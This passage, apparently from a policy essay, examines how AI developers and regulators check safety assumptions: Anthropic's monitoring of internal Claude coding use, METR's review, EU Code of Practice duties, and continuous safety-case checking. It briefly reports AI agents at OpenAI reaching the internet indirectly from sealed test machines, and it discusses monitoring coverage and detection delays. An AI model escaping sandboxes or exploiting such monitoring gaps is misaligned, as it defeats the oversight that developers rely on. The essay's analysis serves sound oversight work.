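Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Claude for programming covered at least 10% of code changes and commands for more than 90% of employees. METR recommended raising this coverage to nearly 100%. The existing coverage produced about 10,000 alerts a week, so the company would need more computing power and a better way to sort alerts.

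The reviewers did not decide whether the model could be released. Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks when METR finished its review, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that record. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, a power METR wants removed. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR says the one passage it reworded did not affect its main conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word on several points that Anthropic settled in private correspondence. METR (2026) has since reviewed part of another Anthropic report, on the risks of models that automate research.

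### What obliges anyone to check?

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to a rule about assumptions. A company that signs it must write a Model Report before putting one of the most capable general-purpose models on the market. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". It must also explain the company's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

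The company must update the report if one of the listed conditions occurs. A serious incident, a new tool or a material change in use can also require an update. When the company changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies. If the risks stop being acceptable, the company must act, if necessary by withdrawing the model.

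The full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as no riskier than one they have already assessed. Signatories can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, which is a much weaker power than Anthropic's veto over METR.

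The company still decides which conditions are foreseeable, and the Code does not require a measurement for each one. When something outside the company undermines the report, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to update it. The company also doesn't have to write a Model Report until it is about to put a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, so it might never have had a report. However, the Code's duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life.

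Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under another part of the Code, businesses that build on a model can ask the developer for documentation and should normally receive it within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The documentation resembles the safety manual that a chip maker gives a car maker, except that the car maker must then check each assumption in the manual.

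Developers set usage policies that forbid customers from activities such as cyberattacks, then look for breaches and close offenders' accounts. Enforcement depends on what the developer can see, so it is weak where the company keeps no data and almost useless for models with published weights. The policy also puts no duty on the developer.

Developers' promises about their own conduct are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Because this wording doesn't commit a company to act, an auditor can't find it in breach for not acting.

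Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. By then, developers will probably have replaced every model they sell today. The audits will also be of limited use for testing deployment assumptions if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own plan, and not whether the plan's assumptions are true.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would breach the accord but would not be acting illegally.

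### Can checking keep up with the model?

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* that software can do much of the updating that a safety argument needs. Their method builds on UL 4600's safety performance indicators. When the data behind an indicator change, the software finds the claims that may no longer hold, and people decide what to do. They demonstrate the method on a template for arguing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks.

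For Heron 2, the software could compare the version in service with release 2.3 every hour, and send a harmless test request along every known route to check the filters. If a request got past them, the software would mark the safeguards goal as unsupported and alert the person who can restrict access.

This method suits AI services better than it suits most machines. A car maker has to recall a faulty part, but an AI company can change a filter for every customer on its own interface within hours. It can also search a year of records for a problem it has just discovered, as Anthropic did in July.

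Sceptics can reply that an indicator detects only the failures it was designed to detect. If each test machine had tried to reach the internet once a minute and stopped the test if it succeeded, this check would probably have exposed Anthropic's mistake on the first day, because the connection was open. It could easily have reported that OpenAI's machines were sealed, because their agents got out indirectly. It would have been useless in the Medicare case, where the agent was supposed to be on the internet. Cârlan and colleagues themselves say that the original argument still has to be correct, especially where the possible harm is severe.

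An alarm also has to reach someone who understands it. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' messages in May. Better software might have passed them on to the people running the July response, or it might just have added another alert to a long queue.

The time it takes to notice a problem matters most. Agents at OpenAI had internet access for 54 days, apart from a short interruption, before the alert on 19 July, and Anthropic's test machines were open for at least 12 weeks. A gap that long in Heron 2's filters would outlast the 30 days an attack takes.

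Continuous checking can therefore support the assumptions about versions, accounts and coverage on an interface that the company runs itself, if the company has tested how quickly it notices a failure. It could run this test by switching off one filter on one route without warning the monitoring staff, sending only harmless test requests through that route, and timing the staff's response. Continuous checking gives much less support to the assumption that nobody has stolen the weights, because detecting a theft does not recover them.
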